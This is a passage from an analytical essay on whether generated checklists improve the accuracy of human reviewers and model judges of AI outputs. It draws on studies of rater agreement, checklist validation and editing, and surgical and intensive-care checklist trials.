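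An unaided first pass should protect a reviewer's written list of faults better than their overall verdict. In the diabetes study, participants all committed to an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, but they still gave up nearly half of their correct answers when the suggestion was wrong. A written list should change less, because a checklist that omits a fault gives the reviewer no reason to cross it out. The reviewer could still change the overall verdict after deciding that a fault matters less because no item asks about it.

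Any benefit could also come from the second look rather than the checklist. When the translators at Google reviewed their own marks, with no help from a machine or a colleague, they marked 30% more errors in Chinese-to-English and 41% more in English-to-German. An experiment in which reviewers make an unaided first pass before seeing the checklist would therefore need a comparison group that reviews each output twice without one.

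## Whether closer agreement between reviewers means better judgement

Higher agreement is the benefit that supporters of checklists report most often, both for the human experts in *InFoBench* and for the model judges that Lee and colleagues tested. Whether it is an improvement depends on its cause, because reviewers will also agree more often if a shared checklist narrows what they look for and so tends to make them miss the same faults.

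### Fewer errors or more shared ones

Suppose two reviewers are checking 20 answers from a shop's chatbot, and eight quote a refund policy that has since changed. Without a checklist, each reviewer gets five verdicts wrong, but they share only one error. They agree on 12 answers, and each reviewer is 75% accurate.

The shop then gives them a generated checklist with items on politeness, completeness and clarity, but none on whether the policy is current. Both reviewers follow the list and pass all eight outdated answers. They now agree on all 20, but each is 60% accurate. If the list also had an item on whether the policy is current, each reviewer might make two errors, with one of them in common. They would then agree on 18 answers and each be 90% accurate.

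| | Errors per reviewer | Shared errors | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 5 | 1 | 12 of 20 | 75% |
| List without the decisive item | 8 | 8 | 20 of 20 | 60% |
| List with the decisive item | 2 | 1 | 18 of 20 | 90% |

Reviewers using a poor list could plausibly be right 60% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues tested two people on misleading pairs of answers, the two people were right 61% of the time with generated lists.

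For pass/fail verdicts, the relationship is exact. If the reviewers' error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, and both are wrong on a share $e_{12}$ of the outputs, then

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2e_{12}$$

Agreement rises if the reviewers make fewer errors, but also if they share more of their errors. When they err independently, the probability that both are wrong, $e_{12}$, is $e_1 e_2$. As long as both are right more than half the time, agreement can then rise only if at least one of them becomes more accurate. Treating agreement as evidence of accuracy relies on that independence, and a shared checklist weakens it because its omissions affect both reviewers.

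Low agreement between reviewers is more informative about their accuracy than high agreement. When two reviewers give different verdicts, at least one is wrong, so two people who agree on 12 of 20 outputs can't average more than 80% accuracy. Reviewers who agree on every output could have any level of accuracy, because they may make the same mistakes.

Shared errors are also harder to catch. The shop could send every disagreement to a third reviewer. Without a list, that person would see eight answers, and judging them all correctly would leave only the one shared error. With the poor list, the reviewers would never disagree, so all eight outdated answers would get through.

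### People who agree with each other

Two groups of people can each be consistent and still measure different things. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared the ratings that three experts and five crowd workers, given the same instructions, had assigned to the same 1,600 summaries in SummEval. For coherence, the reliability of the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd workers. But the correlation between the two groups' averages was only 0.04, and it was below 0.08 for all four qualities rated.

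The experts' scores depended partly on which of 16 systems had written the summary, while the crowd workers' scores varied with the news article but not with the system. Only the experts' scores are therefore useful for comparing systems, although Narayanan does not claim that either group was right. The experts' alpha was 0.41 when they worked alone, slightly below the crowd workers' 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in a second round in which they could see each other's first scores. Lee and colleagues probably took their figure of about 0.7 for SummEval's human raters from that round. Agreement may have risen because the experts corrected their mistakes or because they deferred to each other.

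Neither group had a checklist, but written criteria can produce a similar split. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), a study of toxic language, some pairs of human annotators agreed almost perfectly once they had specific criteria. Yet labels made without criteria matched those made with criteria even less closely than they matched one another. The criteria made people more consistent but also changed what they were judging.

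Reviewers sometimes agree more because they follow a shared rule for doubtful cases. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes a study in which three people classified AI conversations, including by whether a model had changed its position on principle or merely given in. In a pilot, agreement on this question was below the researchers' target of 0.7. They then required a quotation to support any "principled" label, told the annotators to choose "capitulation" when the basis was ambiguous, and added a category for borderline cases. Kappa for one of the models reached 0.74. The researchers acknowledge that the new rules make "principled" labels harder to give. A checklist that tells reviewers to answer no when in doubt would likewise make them both more consistent and stricter.

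Pre-filled judgements have the most obvious effect on agreement, because annotators who accept the same suggestions will match. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling video agreed slightly more when they saw a model's labels (0.67, against 0.62 without). The researchers could not tell whether the model had reduced careless variation or drawn everyone towards its own labels. Such a pull can change a study's conclusions. When Schroeder and colleagues combined five people's labels by majority vote, annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19 quotations about basing vaccination decisions on data, while unaided annotators found four.

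A checklist doesn't always increase agreement, either. For *OmniVCBench* (2026), two cell biologists scored 72 AI-written answers to research questions. Their agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.77 with a rubric for judging research proposals and 0.47 with a checklist for judging critiques. The two instruments covered different qualities, so the format may not explain the gap.

### Clearer wording for model judges

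Judges may disagree because a rubric is unclearly worded. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim tested whether clarifying a rubric would help. They fixed their hypotheses and tests before collecting any results, but recorded the plan in their own version-controlled files rather than in an outside registry.

All five judges were models, three from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI and Google. They first applied each clause of a rubric to a set of practice outputs. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the clauses that caused the most disagreement, using the disputed outputs and the judges' reasons. It never saw human scores. As a control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

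The table shows how agreement changed on SummEval, HealthBench and USR, a collection of chat replies. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges. Agreement with people is measured by rank correlation for SummEval and USR, and by F1 score for HealthBench. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
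| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Han and Kim had set a standard in advance of a gain of at least 0.05 with an interval that excluded zero, and only the rise in consensus on SummEval met it. Rewriting random clauses produced almost no gain there, so it mattered which clauses the editor changed. But the judges moved no closer to the experts. Agreement with physicians on HealthBench fell, though the fall was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

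The likely reason is that the editor had no way to know which reading of an ambiguous clause the experts had used, so it could make the judges settle on a different one. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels to decide what they should mean. Their study could have missed a small improvement, and three of the five judges came from the same family as the editor.

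In a preliminary check, two AI judges made the same error. One HealthBench criterion passes an answer only if it does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim wrote an answer containing only such requests, and both Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna passed it, even though Haiku's explanation included a statement that the answer should fail. Negative wording may confuse human reviewers too, which is another reason to write items so that "yes" always means success.

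Agreement can also fall as judgement improves. In one case from *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, three model judges gave more than 9 out of 10 to a pitch for a for-profit tutoring company in China, although the government had banned that kind of business in 2021. The researchers then had each judge set out what it knew about the subject before writing its own rubric. Two judges found serious problems and lowered their scores to 6.5 and 3.7, while the third stayed at 9.9. The study had no human labels, so it can't show how often lower agreement meant better judgement.

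Agreement among models is a better sign of good judgement when an output can be checked. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five model judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The models' scores for how acceptable the language was correlated with each other about as well as the people's did (0.356 and 0.357), but the correlation between models and people was only 0.207. For whether an answer met the verifiable requirements of its task, the correlation between models and people was 0.418, not far below the 0.474 between people.

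### Rubric changes that bring models closer to people

Huynh and colleagues studied which changes to a rubric increase agreement between people and model judges. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score school essays and *InFoBench* answers that people had already scored. Only the models received the edited rubrics. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the outputs identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

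Adding examples of good, middling and poor work, adding context about the task, and having the model judge each criterion in a separate prompt all tended to help. Together, these changes raised GPT-4o's agreement with people about word choice in one set of essays from 0.439 to 0.554. The results for Llama were less consistent. Examples did not reliably help with the *InFoBench* items, perhaps because each request has its own items and the examples came from other requests.

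When GPT-4o and Llama answered all the yes/no items on an *InFoBench* checklist at once, they tended to say yes, and their agreement with people (tau) was only about 0.17 each. When they answered each item in a separate request, tau rose to 0.464 for GPT-4o and 0.445 for Llama. Agreement was still slightly higher when people and models both gave a single overall score (0.536 and 0.470).

More complex rubrics tended to lower agreement. For one set of essays, the overall rubric required the judge to weigh elaboration, organisation, fluency and awareness of the audience together, and GPT-4o usually agreed with people more closely on separate criteria. For two other sets with simpler overall rubrics, separate criteria usually did no better. Strict rules for combining scores also tended to lower agreement. In some comparisons, one essay counted as better than another only if it scored at least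 as well on every criterion, so disagreement about one criterion could change the result.

These findings are about getting a model to reproduce human verdicts, which improves accuracy only if those verdicts are right. GPT-4o's overall scores matched those of the *InFoBench* experts much better when all three experts had given the same score (0.792) than when all three had differed (0.220). The experts may have agreed because those answers were plainly good or bad. Huynh and colleagues did not give the edited rubrics to people, so it is unclear whether human reviewers would also benefit from examples or from seeing one item at a time.

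### Tasks with no single right answer

Reviewers can sometimes disagree without either making an error. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes two answers to someone who asks how to get to campus. One suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions the cost, while the other briefly recommends a single option. The rubric has four criteria: naming two options, mentioning cost, selecting one option, and using at most 12 words. The first answer meets the first two criteria, and the second meets the others.

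If the first two criteria each carry 35% of the weight and the others 15% each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights reversed, it loses by the same margin. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every item and still prefer different answers, because one cares more about information and the other about brevity. Fixed weights would make their verdicts match, but whoever set the weights would be choosing between those preferences for them.

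People often differ over the criteria as well. Pan and colleagues examined human ratings in a collection called MultiPref, in cases where one answer was rated at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. A person's overall preference contradicted their own ratings of the criteria only 0.6% of the time, but it contradicted the average ratings of other people 28.8% of the time. A rule for combining items would not remove disagreement over the criteria.

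Detailed instructions can remove much of the disagreement between reviewers. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 in the group that judged whether they personally felt a post was hateful. A short definition of hate speech did not help (0.15), but detailed guidelines raised kappa to 0.78. A brief checklist with vague items may have as little effect as the short definition.

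The first group did not necessarily judge worse than the third. Its members were reporting their own views, so their labels should have differed wherever their views did. Röttger and colleagues argue that developers should decide in advance whether they want to record a range of beliefs or apply one belief consistently. They cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely than others to rate African American English as toxic. A checklist that treats slang as a fault could lead all annotators to give the same rating, and developers would not learn that some readers saw nothing wrong.

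If reviewers are to apply one belief, someone has to choose it. People who write guidelines make that choice, and others can read the guidelines and object. A generated checklist is just as easy to read, but the model has selected the belief, and the developers may not realise there was a choice to make.

### Consistency for its own sake

Agreement can be valuable even when several verdicts are defensible. When a social media company moderates posts under a single policy, users who post nearly the same thing should get the same decision, whoever reviews it. This consistency matters to users even if they dislike the policy. In the hate speech experiment, two people gave a post different labels about 26% of the time when they used their own judgement, and about 6% of the time when they used the detailed guidelines.

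Once a company has chosen a policy, disagreement also helps with quality control because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, it shows that either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work. Shared errors are easy to correct once someone finds them. The shop in the earlier example could fix all eight wrong verdicts by adding one item, whereas errors made for different reasons would need different fixes. But a consistent standard can still be unfair to some people, as when reviewers reject every answer written in a particular dialect.

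Consistent errors do less harm when developers only want to compare two versions of a model. If a checklist wrongly fails 10% of the sound outputs from each version, the better version can still score higher. If a different unaided reviewer judges each version, the difference in scores might only reflect which reviewer was stricter. The checklist comparison becomes misleading if the errors affect one version more than the other, for example because it writes in a style that the checklist penalises.

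## Whether validation and human editing can correct a generated checklist

Developers can test a generated checklist and edit it if it does badly. They can have experts rate the items, compare the list's scores with human ratings, or apply the list to outputs they already know to be sound or flawed. These tests measure different things, so a list can pass one and fail another.

### Expert approval

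*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* includes an unusually careful test of expert approval. Its benchmark has 615 questions from business-school cases. A model turned the instructor's solution to each question into a checklist, and a model judge used the checklist to score other models' answers. Three annotators experienced in grading business cases worked through the same ten assignments. For each assignment, they wrote their own checklist and used it to score an answer before they saw the generated checklist or the score it produced.

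The annotators rated all the generated lists acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 96% of comparisons, they found the generated list either closely aligned with their own or different but still valid. Yet the automated scores often differed from the human scores. The rank correlation was 0.54, only 40% of the automated scores came within ten percentage points of the annotator's, and the automated scores were 6.4 points more lenient on average.

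The annotators differed almost as much from one another. Only 46.7% of their scores for the same answer were within ten points of each other, and for one answer they ranged from 0% to 100%. The generated lists may therefore be about as good as the ones the annotators wrote. But experts can accept a list as valid and still score the same answer very differently with their own list, so their approval is weak evidence that the two lists will produce similar scores.

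An expert who rates an item judges whether it is sensible to ask, but a sensible item can still cause sound outputs to fail. The expert also has to notice what the list leaves out, and people did this badly when they examined incomplete fault trees. These three annotators could compare the generated list with their own, but an expert who reads only the generated list cannot. Nobody in the study reviewed answers both with and without an approved list, so the annotators' approval is not evidence that the lists improve human verdicts. The researchers claim only that the automated scores are good enough to track progress across models.

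Small error rates are especially hard to spot by reading. In the earlier example, ten items that each wrongly fail 5% of sound outputs together reject about 40% of them if the errors are independent and one failed item fails the whole output. An expert who tried one of these items on 20 sound outputs would expect one false fail and have a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of seeing none. For 95% of sound outputs to pass the whole list, each item could wrongly fail only about 0.5% of them, and measuring that rate would take hundreds of outputs. Testing the complete list is much easier, because a 40% loss is obvious after a few dozen sound outputs. The loss is smaller if the errors overlap, and would be only 5% if all ten items failed the same outputs.

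### Correlation with human ratings

In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) used checklists to compare AI-written research ideas, experiment plans and papers with human ones. A model wrote the checklist items from the human work, annotators removed or revised the vague ones, and a model judge applied the final checklist. Three annotators also gave 20 examples an overall score from 0 to 4. The checklist scores had rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.70 with the human scores, compared with 0.50 to 0.64 for models that gave a single score without a checklist.

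However, the comparison is biased towards the checklists. Each checklist had several sections, and the researchers chose the section weights that made its scores correlate best with human judgements. They report no separate examples for checking those weights. Weights that fit a small sample well usually do worse on new examples, so some of the checklists' lead may disappear. The sample is also too small for a precise estimate. With 20 examples, a correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

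Verdicts can be wrong even when the correlation is high. If a checklist lowered every output's score by 30 points, the ranking would stay the same and the rank correlation would still be 1, but many sound outputs would fall below the pass mark.

A correlation can also come mostly from easy cases. In *PPT-EVAL*, Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) built rubrics for 120 PowerPoint editing tasks. To test the rubrics, annotators made two to four attempts at each of 30 tasks, deliberately leaving some unfinished. The rubric scores matched the intended order well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.77. The rubrics correctly classified every attempt with no progress and 89% of the perfect ones, but only 44% of those with some progress and 62% of those with significant progress. Reviewers can tell an untouched file from a finished one without a rubric, and they need the most help with outputs that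 are nearly right.

A model judge's verdicts can match human ones for reasons that have little to do with the checklist items it is given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of rubric criteria for health conversations while leaving the answers unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed its verdict every time, but the judge tested did so in only 16.8% of pairs for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. A test that uses such a judge mostly measures the judge's own opinion of the answers.

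### Verdicts on labelled outputs

The most direct way to test a checklist is to apply it to outputs already labelled as sound or flawed, which shows developers which sound outputs it rejects and which flawed ones it passes. Asgari and colleagues ran a detailed test of this kind, although only model judges applied the checklists. They invented 12 cloud systems and planted two security weaknesses in each, along with minor problems that a report could mention or leave out. Their first test used 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones. Each flawed report missed a weakness, invented one, placed one in the wrong part of the system or overstated its effects.

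The researchers wrote six items for each system, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote twelve. A report passed only if it met every item. Of the correct reports, 96% to 98% passed with the hand-written items and 2% to 8% with the generated ones, whether the judge saw the items as a checklist, a paragraph or a set of five-point scales. The judge rejected every flawed report with either full list, so the generated list's extra strictness did not help the judge catch more of them. When the judge used just the four items that Opus ranked as most important, still only 21% of the correct reports passed. Using a different Claude model as the judge changed these results by only a few points.

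Without a list, the judges passed every correct report, but they also passed 75% to 100% of the reports that missed a weakness. The hand-written list fixed this problem. The generated list also fixed it, but led the judges to reject correct reports.

Nearly every generated item that failed a correct report required something outside the task. One was "Does the report recommend disabling anonymous access?", although the reports only had to describe weaknesses, not say how to fix them. An expert could easily approve this item, because advice on fixing a problem is reasonable to want in a security report. The mistake becomes clear only when someone applies the item to reports that are already good enough and sees them fail.

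The comparison favors the hand-written items, because the people who wrote them also planted the weaknesses and decided what a correct report should contain. An outside expert might have written worse items. Human reviewers who weigh the items together might also reject fewer sound outputs than a strict rule does, but Asgari and colleagues did not test people. In their test of whether answers and summaries were faithful to their sources, only 41% of faithful responses passed when the strict rule was applied to the ten generic items, compared with 75% when the judge read the same items as a paragraph and gave one overall verdict.

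A labelled test also can't show how a list handles faults that are missing from the test set. In a second test with 108 reports, each system had an additional real weakness that the people who wrote the lists had not seen. The hand-written items, which had looked nearly perfect on the first set of reports, caught none of the 12 reports that omitted this weakness but were otherwise correct.

### Why accuracy can hide false fails

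A checklist's accuracy also depends on the mix of sound and flawed outputs. Developers often build test sets by planting faults, so most of the outputs are flawed, and a checklist that rejects nearly everything will usually be right. The table compares the hand-written items with a generated list of four to ten items per system. The first two rows show results from the 108 reports, and the others apply the accuracy formula given at the start to different mixes.

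| | Generated list | Hand-written list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports passed | 5.6% | 97.2% |
| Flawed reports caught | 98.6% | 83.3% |
| Accuracy if half the reports are flawed | 52.1% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy if 90% of the reports are flawed | 89.3% | 84.7% |

If ten of every 100 reports are sound, the generated list's overall accuracy would be $0.9 \times 98.6\% + 0.1 \times 5.6\%$, or 89.3%. This is higher than the hand-written list's accuracy, even though the generated list would wrongly reject nine or all ten of the sound reports. Rejecting every report without reading it would be 90% accurate. Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting either both the share of sound outputs passed and the share of flawed outputs caught, or their average.

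### Self-review and labelled examples

Asking a model to review a checklist takes little effort but can make the list worse. Asgari and colleagues had Claude models revise lists for four rounds, looking for ambiguous items, gaps, and flaws that no item would catch. When Opus started from the hand-written items, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another. Across the 12 systems, the number of items that required advice on fixing a problem rose from one to 13. The smaller Haiku model did as much damage, and Sonnet reduced the share to 64%.

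Having Opus write its own tests did not help either. Opus wrote sample reports and the verdict each should receive, and a judge then applied the generated list to them. The judge's verdicts matched the intended ones on at least 71 of the 72 reports in every round, but the list still rejected 94% of the real correct reports. The reports Opus wrote as good examples included advice on how to fix problems, so its tests contained the same mistake as its list.

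Labels worked much better. The researchers gave Opus 36 reports from four of the systems, each marked only pass or fail, together with the judge's answers under the current list. Opus inferred from the labels that advice was optional, and it rewrote the lists for all 12 systems once. The share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to more than 80%, and was 75% on the eight systems for which Opus had no labels. The new lists still caught every flawed report the old ones had.

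It had also added an open item asking whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. With this item, the lists caught all 12 reports that omitted the unexpected weakness. This is some support for ending a checklist with an open item, but the judge had a complete inventory of each system to check against. Reviewers of ordinary AI outputs rarely have anything comparable.

More self-review undid these gains. Opus deleted the open item for nearly every system, once describing it as "the vague completeness check". The share of unexpected omissions that the lists caught then fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another. Sonnet turned the item into a closed list of the weaknesses it expected, with much the same result. On the faithfulness task, which used human labels, learning from 48 labelled responses raised the share of faithful responses that passed from 43% to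 71%, and one round of self-review lowered it to 46%.

The lists of security items stayed as good as before when the model could only delete or merge items. But the same restriction lowered the score by eight points on a set of conversation summaries, where merging produced longer items that more of the good summaries failed.

### Credit for each item and a gate on revisions

Before editing a list, developers need to know what each item contributes. Counting failures isn't enough, because three items may all catch the same fault. Asgari and colleagues instead divide each rejected output equally among the items that failed it. If $F_i$ is the set of items that failed output $i$, each item in the set receives

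$$\frac{1}{|F_i|}$$

and the other items receive nothing. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. If someone adds the items to an empty checklist in random order, the output fails as soon as the first item in $F_i$ arrives, and each item in the set is equally likely to be first.

An item's shares of flawed outputs add up to its credit, and its shares of sound outputs add up to its blame. An item has a unique catch if it is the only one to fail a flawed output. Asgari and colleagues illustrate this with four items, A to D, and five outputs:

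| Output | Items that failed it | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flawed) | A | 1 | | | |
| 2 (flawed) | A, B | 1/2 | 1/2 | | |
| 3 (flawed) | B, C, D | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 (sound) | D | | | | 1 |
| 5 (sound) | None | | | | |
| Total credit | | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Total blame | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A should stay, because deleting it would let the faulty output 1 pass. Deleting D would stop the checklist from wrongly rejecting output 4, and B and C would still catch output 3. B or C could also be deleted, but deleting B, C and D would leave nothing to catch output 3. Developers therefore have to recalculate the totals after every deletion. Even an item with no credit may catch a fault that none of the labelled outputs contains.

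Measured this way, self-review removed the wrong items. Of the 186 security items the models deleted, 78 had a unique catch and only two had any blame.

Asgari and colleagues then used these totals in a gate, a set of rules that decides which proposed changes to accept. The gate blocked the deletion of any item with a unique catch, any new item with blame, and any rewrite that added a false fail or lost a unique catch. These rules alone did not protect the open item, because the labels included too few unexpected omissions to show its value. The strongest version of the gate therefore also froze every item that came from a person or from labelled examples, and blocked new items that failed more than half of all reports.

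With this gate, nine of ten series of revisions ended within five points of where they started. In the tenth, the gate accepted a rewritten item as if it were new, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75% to 58%. A simpler gate, which only checked that results on the labelled reports hardly changed, accepted a revision that cut that share from 96% to 71% on other systems. People still have to supply the labels that make a checklist good, because even the best gate can only keep it from getting worse.

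### Criteria that change during grading

People who label outputs may not know exactly what they want until they have seen some. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this when nine industry practitioners tried their tool, EvalGen. GPT-4 suggests criteria for a task, which the user can edit, delete or add to. While EvalGen generates several automatic checks for each criterion, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then keeps the checks that pass the good outputs and fail the bad ones.

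The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading led them to add new criteria, reinterpret old ones, and sometimes go back to change earlier grades. This happened even when they graded some outputs before choosing any criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that people can't settle all their criteria before judging outputs. If so, even a conscientious expert can't fully correct a checklist by reading it before grading. But the study was small and qualitative, so it can't show whether the later criteria were better.

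Later researchers have questioned what the changes mean. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compares criteria from subject experts, lay users and a model before and after they saw outputs. The researchers found similar changes but ask whether people were learning what mattered or only reacting to the particular outputs they saw. They also suggest that people who see the same outputs may revise their criteria in similar ways, so agreement on a new criterion doesn't prove it is important. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a model's criteria also expanded as it compared new outputs.

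Some edits seem intended to correct how a model judge works rather than to change the standard it applies. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), 15 practitioners refined criteria for a model judge. The most common kind of change, at 37%, made the criteria more specific, but one user added an instruction to judge each summary independently. A human reviewer would gain little from such an item.

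In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over two rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. For instance, they confused correctness with depth and wanted details that the prompt had not requested. Using their verdicts to correct a checklist might have added the same kind of unrequested item that ruined the generated security checklists.

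Changing standards also complicate validation, because a checklist that matches an expert's verdicts now may not match them later. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a way to correct for this. People rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, and each wave included the same control idea. The researchers subtracted the change in each person's rating of the control from that person's second-wave ratings of the other ideas. Developers could similarly have experts regrade a few old outputs whenever they update a checklist.

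A sensible procedure would be to have experts grade a batch of outputs, edit the checklist, and then grade the batch again with the edited checklist. They should also test it on a second batch they did not see while editing. If the checklist does well only on the first batch, the edits probably fit those outputs too closely.

### What editing costs

Gandhi and colleagues provide one of the few figures for how long editing takes. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 drafted the PowerPoint rubrics, and six experts corrected them in two rounds. The work took about 150 hours for 120 tasks, or 75 minutes per task. At the $59 an hour that Qin and colleagues assumed for an expert, each rubric would cost about $74 to edit. If reviewers used a rubric for 100 outputs, the editing would add only 45 seconds to each review, but for a single output it would probably take longer than the review.

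The experts had to fix more than 81% of the drafts. One task was to rearrange a slide into three columns and add a comparison. The draft checked for a three-column layout, but not whether the content was in the columns or the comparison was there, so the experts added both checks. Another draft tested for a light blue background with code so fragile that it could reject a correct slide. Others contained redundant checks. Omissions, false fails and duplicates also affect generated checklists.

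The experts were instructed to test the draft rubrics by trying out different levels of task completion, from no progress to a perfect result, and checking the resulting scores. Even after two rounds, the test on 30 tasks revealed more faults for them to fix.

These rubrics were more complicated than a plain checklist because they awarded partial credit and many of their checks were computer programs, which the experts sometimes had to debug. Editing a list of ordinary questions should take less time. Gandhi and colleagues believe that the drafts greatly sped up the work, but they did not time anyone writing a rubric from scratch, so the time saved by editing a draft is unknown.

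Labelling outputs may be a faster way to correct many lists at once. If an expert needed two minutes to label each of the 36 security reports, the whole set would take 72 minutes, about as long as the experts spent on one PowerPoint rubric. Those labels improved the lists for 12 systems. The estimate is rough because Asgari and colleagues knew the right labels from how they had built the reports, and labelling real reports could take much longer.

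### Whether editors anchor on the draft

An editor who starts from a draft may keep too much of it. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggested labels adopted many that they would not have chosen alone, and a draft checklist item is a similar suggestion. Omissions are probably the greater risk, because an editor can see and fix a badly worded item but has to think of a missing one unprompted.

The PowerPoint experts made many corrections to the draft, and some of them filled gaps. But the draft may still have anchored them, because the correction rate doesn't show how many faults they overlooked or whether they would have chosen different criteria without it. Trying the rubric on sample solutions probably helped, since a flawed file that passes suggests the rubric is missing something.

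The business-case annotators avoided the problem by writing their own lists first. An editor could do the same and then use the generated list only to look for additions. This should protect the editor's own ideas, but it gives up much of the time a draft might save. As a compromise, the editor could note the few most important requirements before opening the draft.

To measure time and anchoring, researchers could randomly assign experts to write a checklist from scratch, edit a generated one, or note their own requirements before editing a generated one. They would record how long each expert took, then give the finished checklists to reviewers who had not seen the drafts. They would compare how many planted faults the reviewers caught with each type of checklist and how many sound outputs they rejected.

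## What checklist trials in medicine show

Medical researchers have often compared how people do the same work with and without a checklist, a comparison that AI evaluation mostly lacks. In the trials below, people both wrote and used the checklists. The results vary widely, partly because medical checklists serve two different purposes.

### Reminders to act and aids to judgement

An action checklist reminds people to do things they already know how to do. One item on the World Health Organization's surgical checklist is whether the patient has had antibiotics in the hour before the first incision. If not, someone can usually give them. A judgement checklist helps a person reach a conclusion. An item for reading an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, might be whether the rhythm is normal. A doctor has to interpret the recording to answer, and may get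 it wrong.

Reviewing an AI output is closer to reading an ECG than to performing surgery. A reviewer has to decide whether a summary captures the key points, and can't make it do so. Evidence from diagnosis should therefore count for more here than evidence from surgery, even though the surgical studies are much larger. Safety measures may also achieve less in diagnosis than in surgery. According to *Toward Safer Diagnoses* (2026), a review of diagnostic error, diagnosis is harder to make safe because diseases are unpredictable and change over time.

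The surgical evidence applies best to the few items in a review of AI output that resemble those on a surgical checklist, such as "Have you opened every source that the answer cites?" and "Have you run the code?" These are reminders to act, and a reviewer who answers no can immediately do the missed step.

### Trials in surgery and intensive care

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested it at eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania, India and the United States. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Major complications fell by more than a third and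 deaths by almost half.

Hospitals around the world then adopted the checklist quickly. Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one, which made it possible to study its effect in ordinary practice. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and the three months after 101 hospitals introduced a checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations. Neither deaths nor complications changed significantly.

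Neither of those studies had a randomised comparison group. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial that did. In this stepped-wedge trial, five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals all eventually adopted the checklist, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison. The trial covered 2,212 operations before the checklist was introduced and 3,083 after. Complications fell sharply, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant.

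In the largest randomised trial, a checklist programme in intensive care did not reduce deaths. Cavalcanti, Bozza and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of a Quality Improvement Intervention with Daily Round Checklists*, randomly assigned 118 Brazilian units, with 6,761 patients, to routine care or to a programme that combined a daily checklist, daily goals, and prompts to make sure that clinicians followed through. The checklist covered 11 care processes, including nutrition, sedation and readiness to come off a ventilator (American College of Cardiology, *Use of Care Process Checklists May Not Result in Quality Improvement*, 2016).

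Checklists had a much clearer effect in a simulated operating room. Seventeen teams faced a total of 106 staged crises, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and relied on memory for the rest. Every team did better with the checklists.

| Study | Design | Measure | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
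| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, 8 hospitals | Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| | | Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals | Complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| | | Deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues | Random order, 5 specialties | Complications | 19.9% | 12.4% |
| | | Deaths | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Cavalcanti and colleagues | Randomised, 118 units | Deaths | 34.8% | 32.9% |
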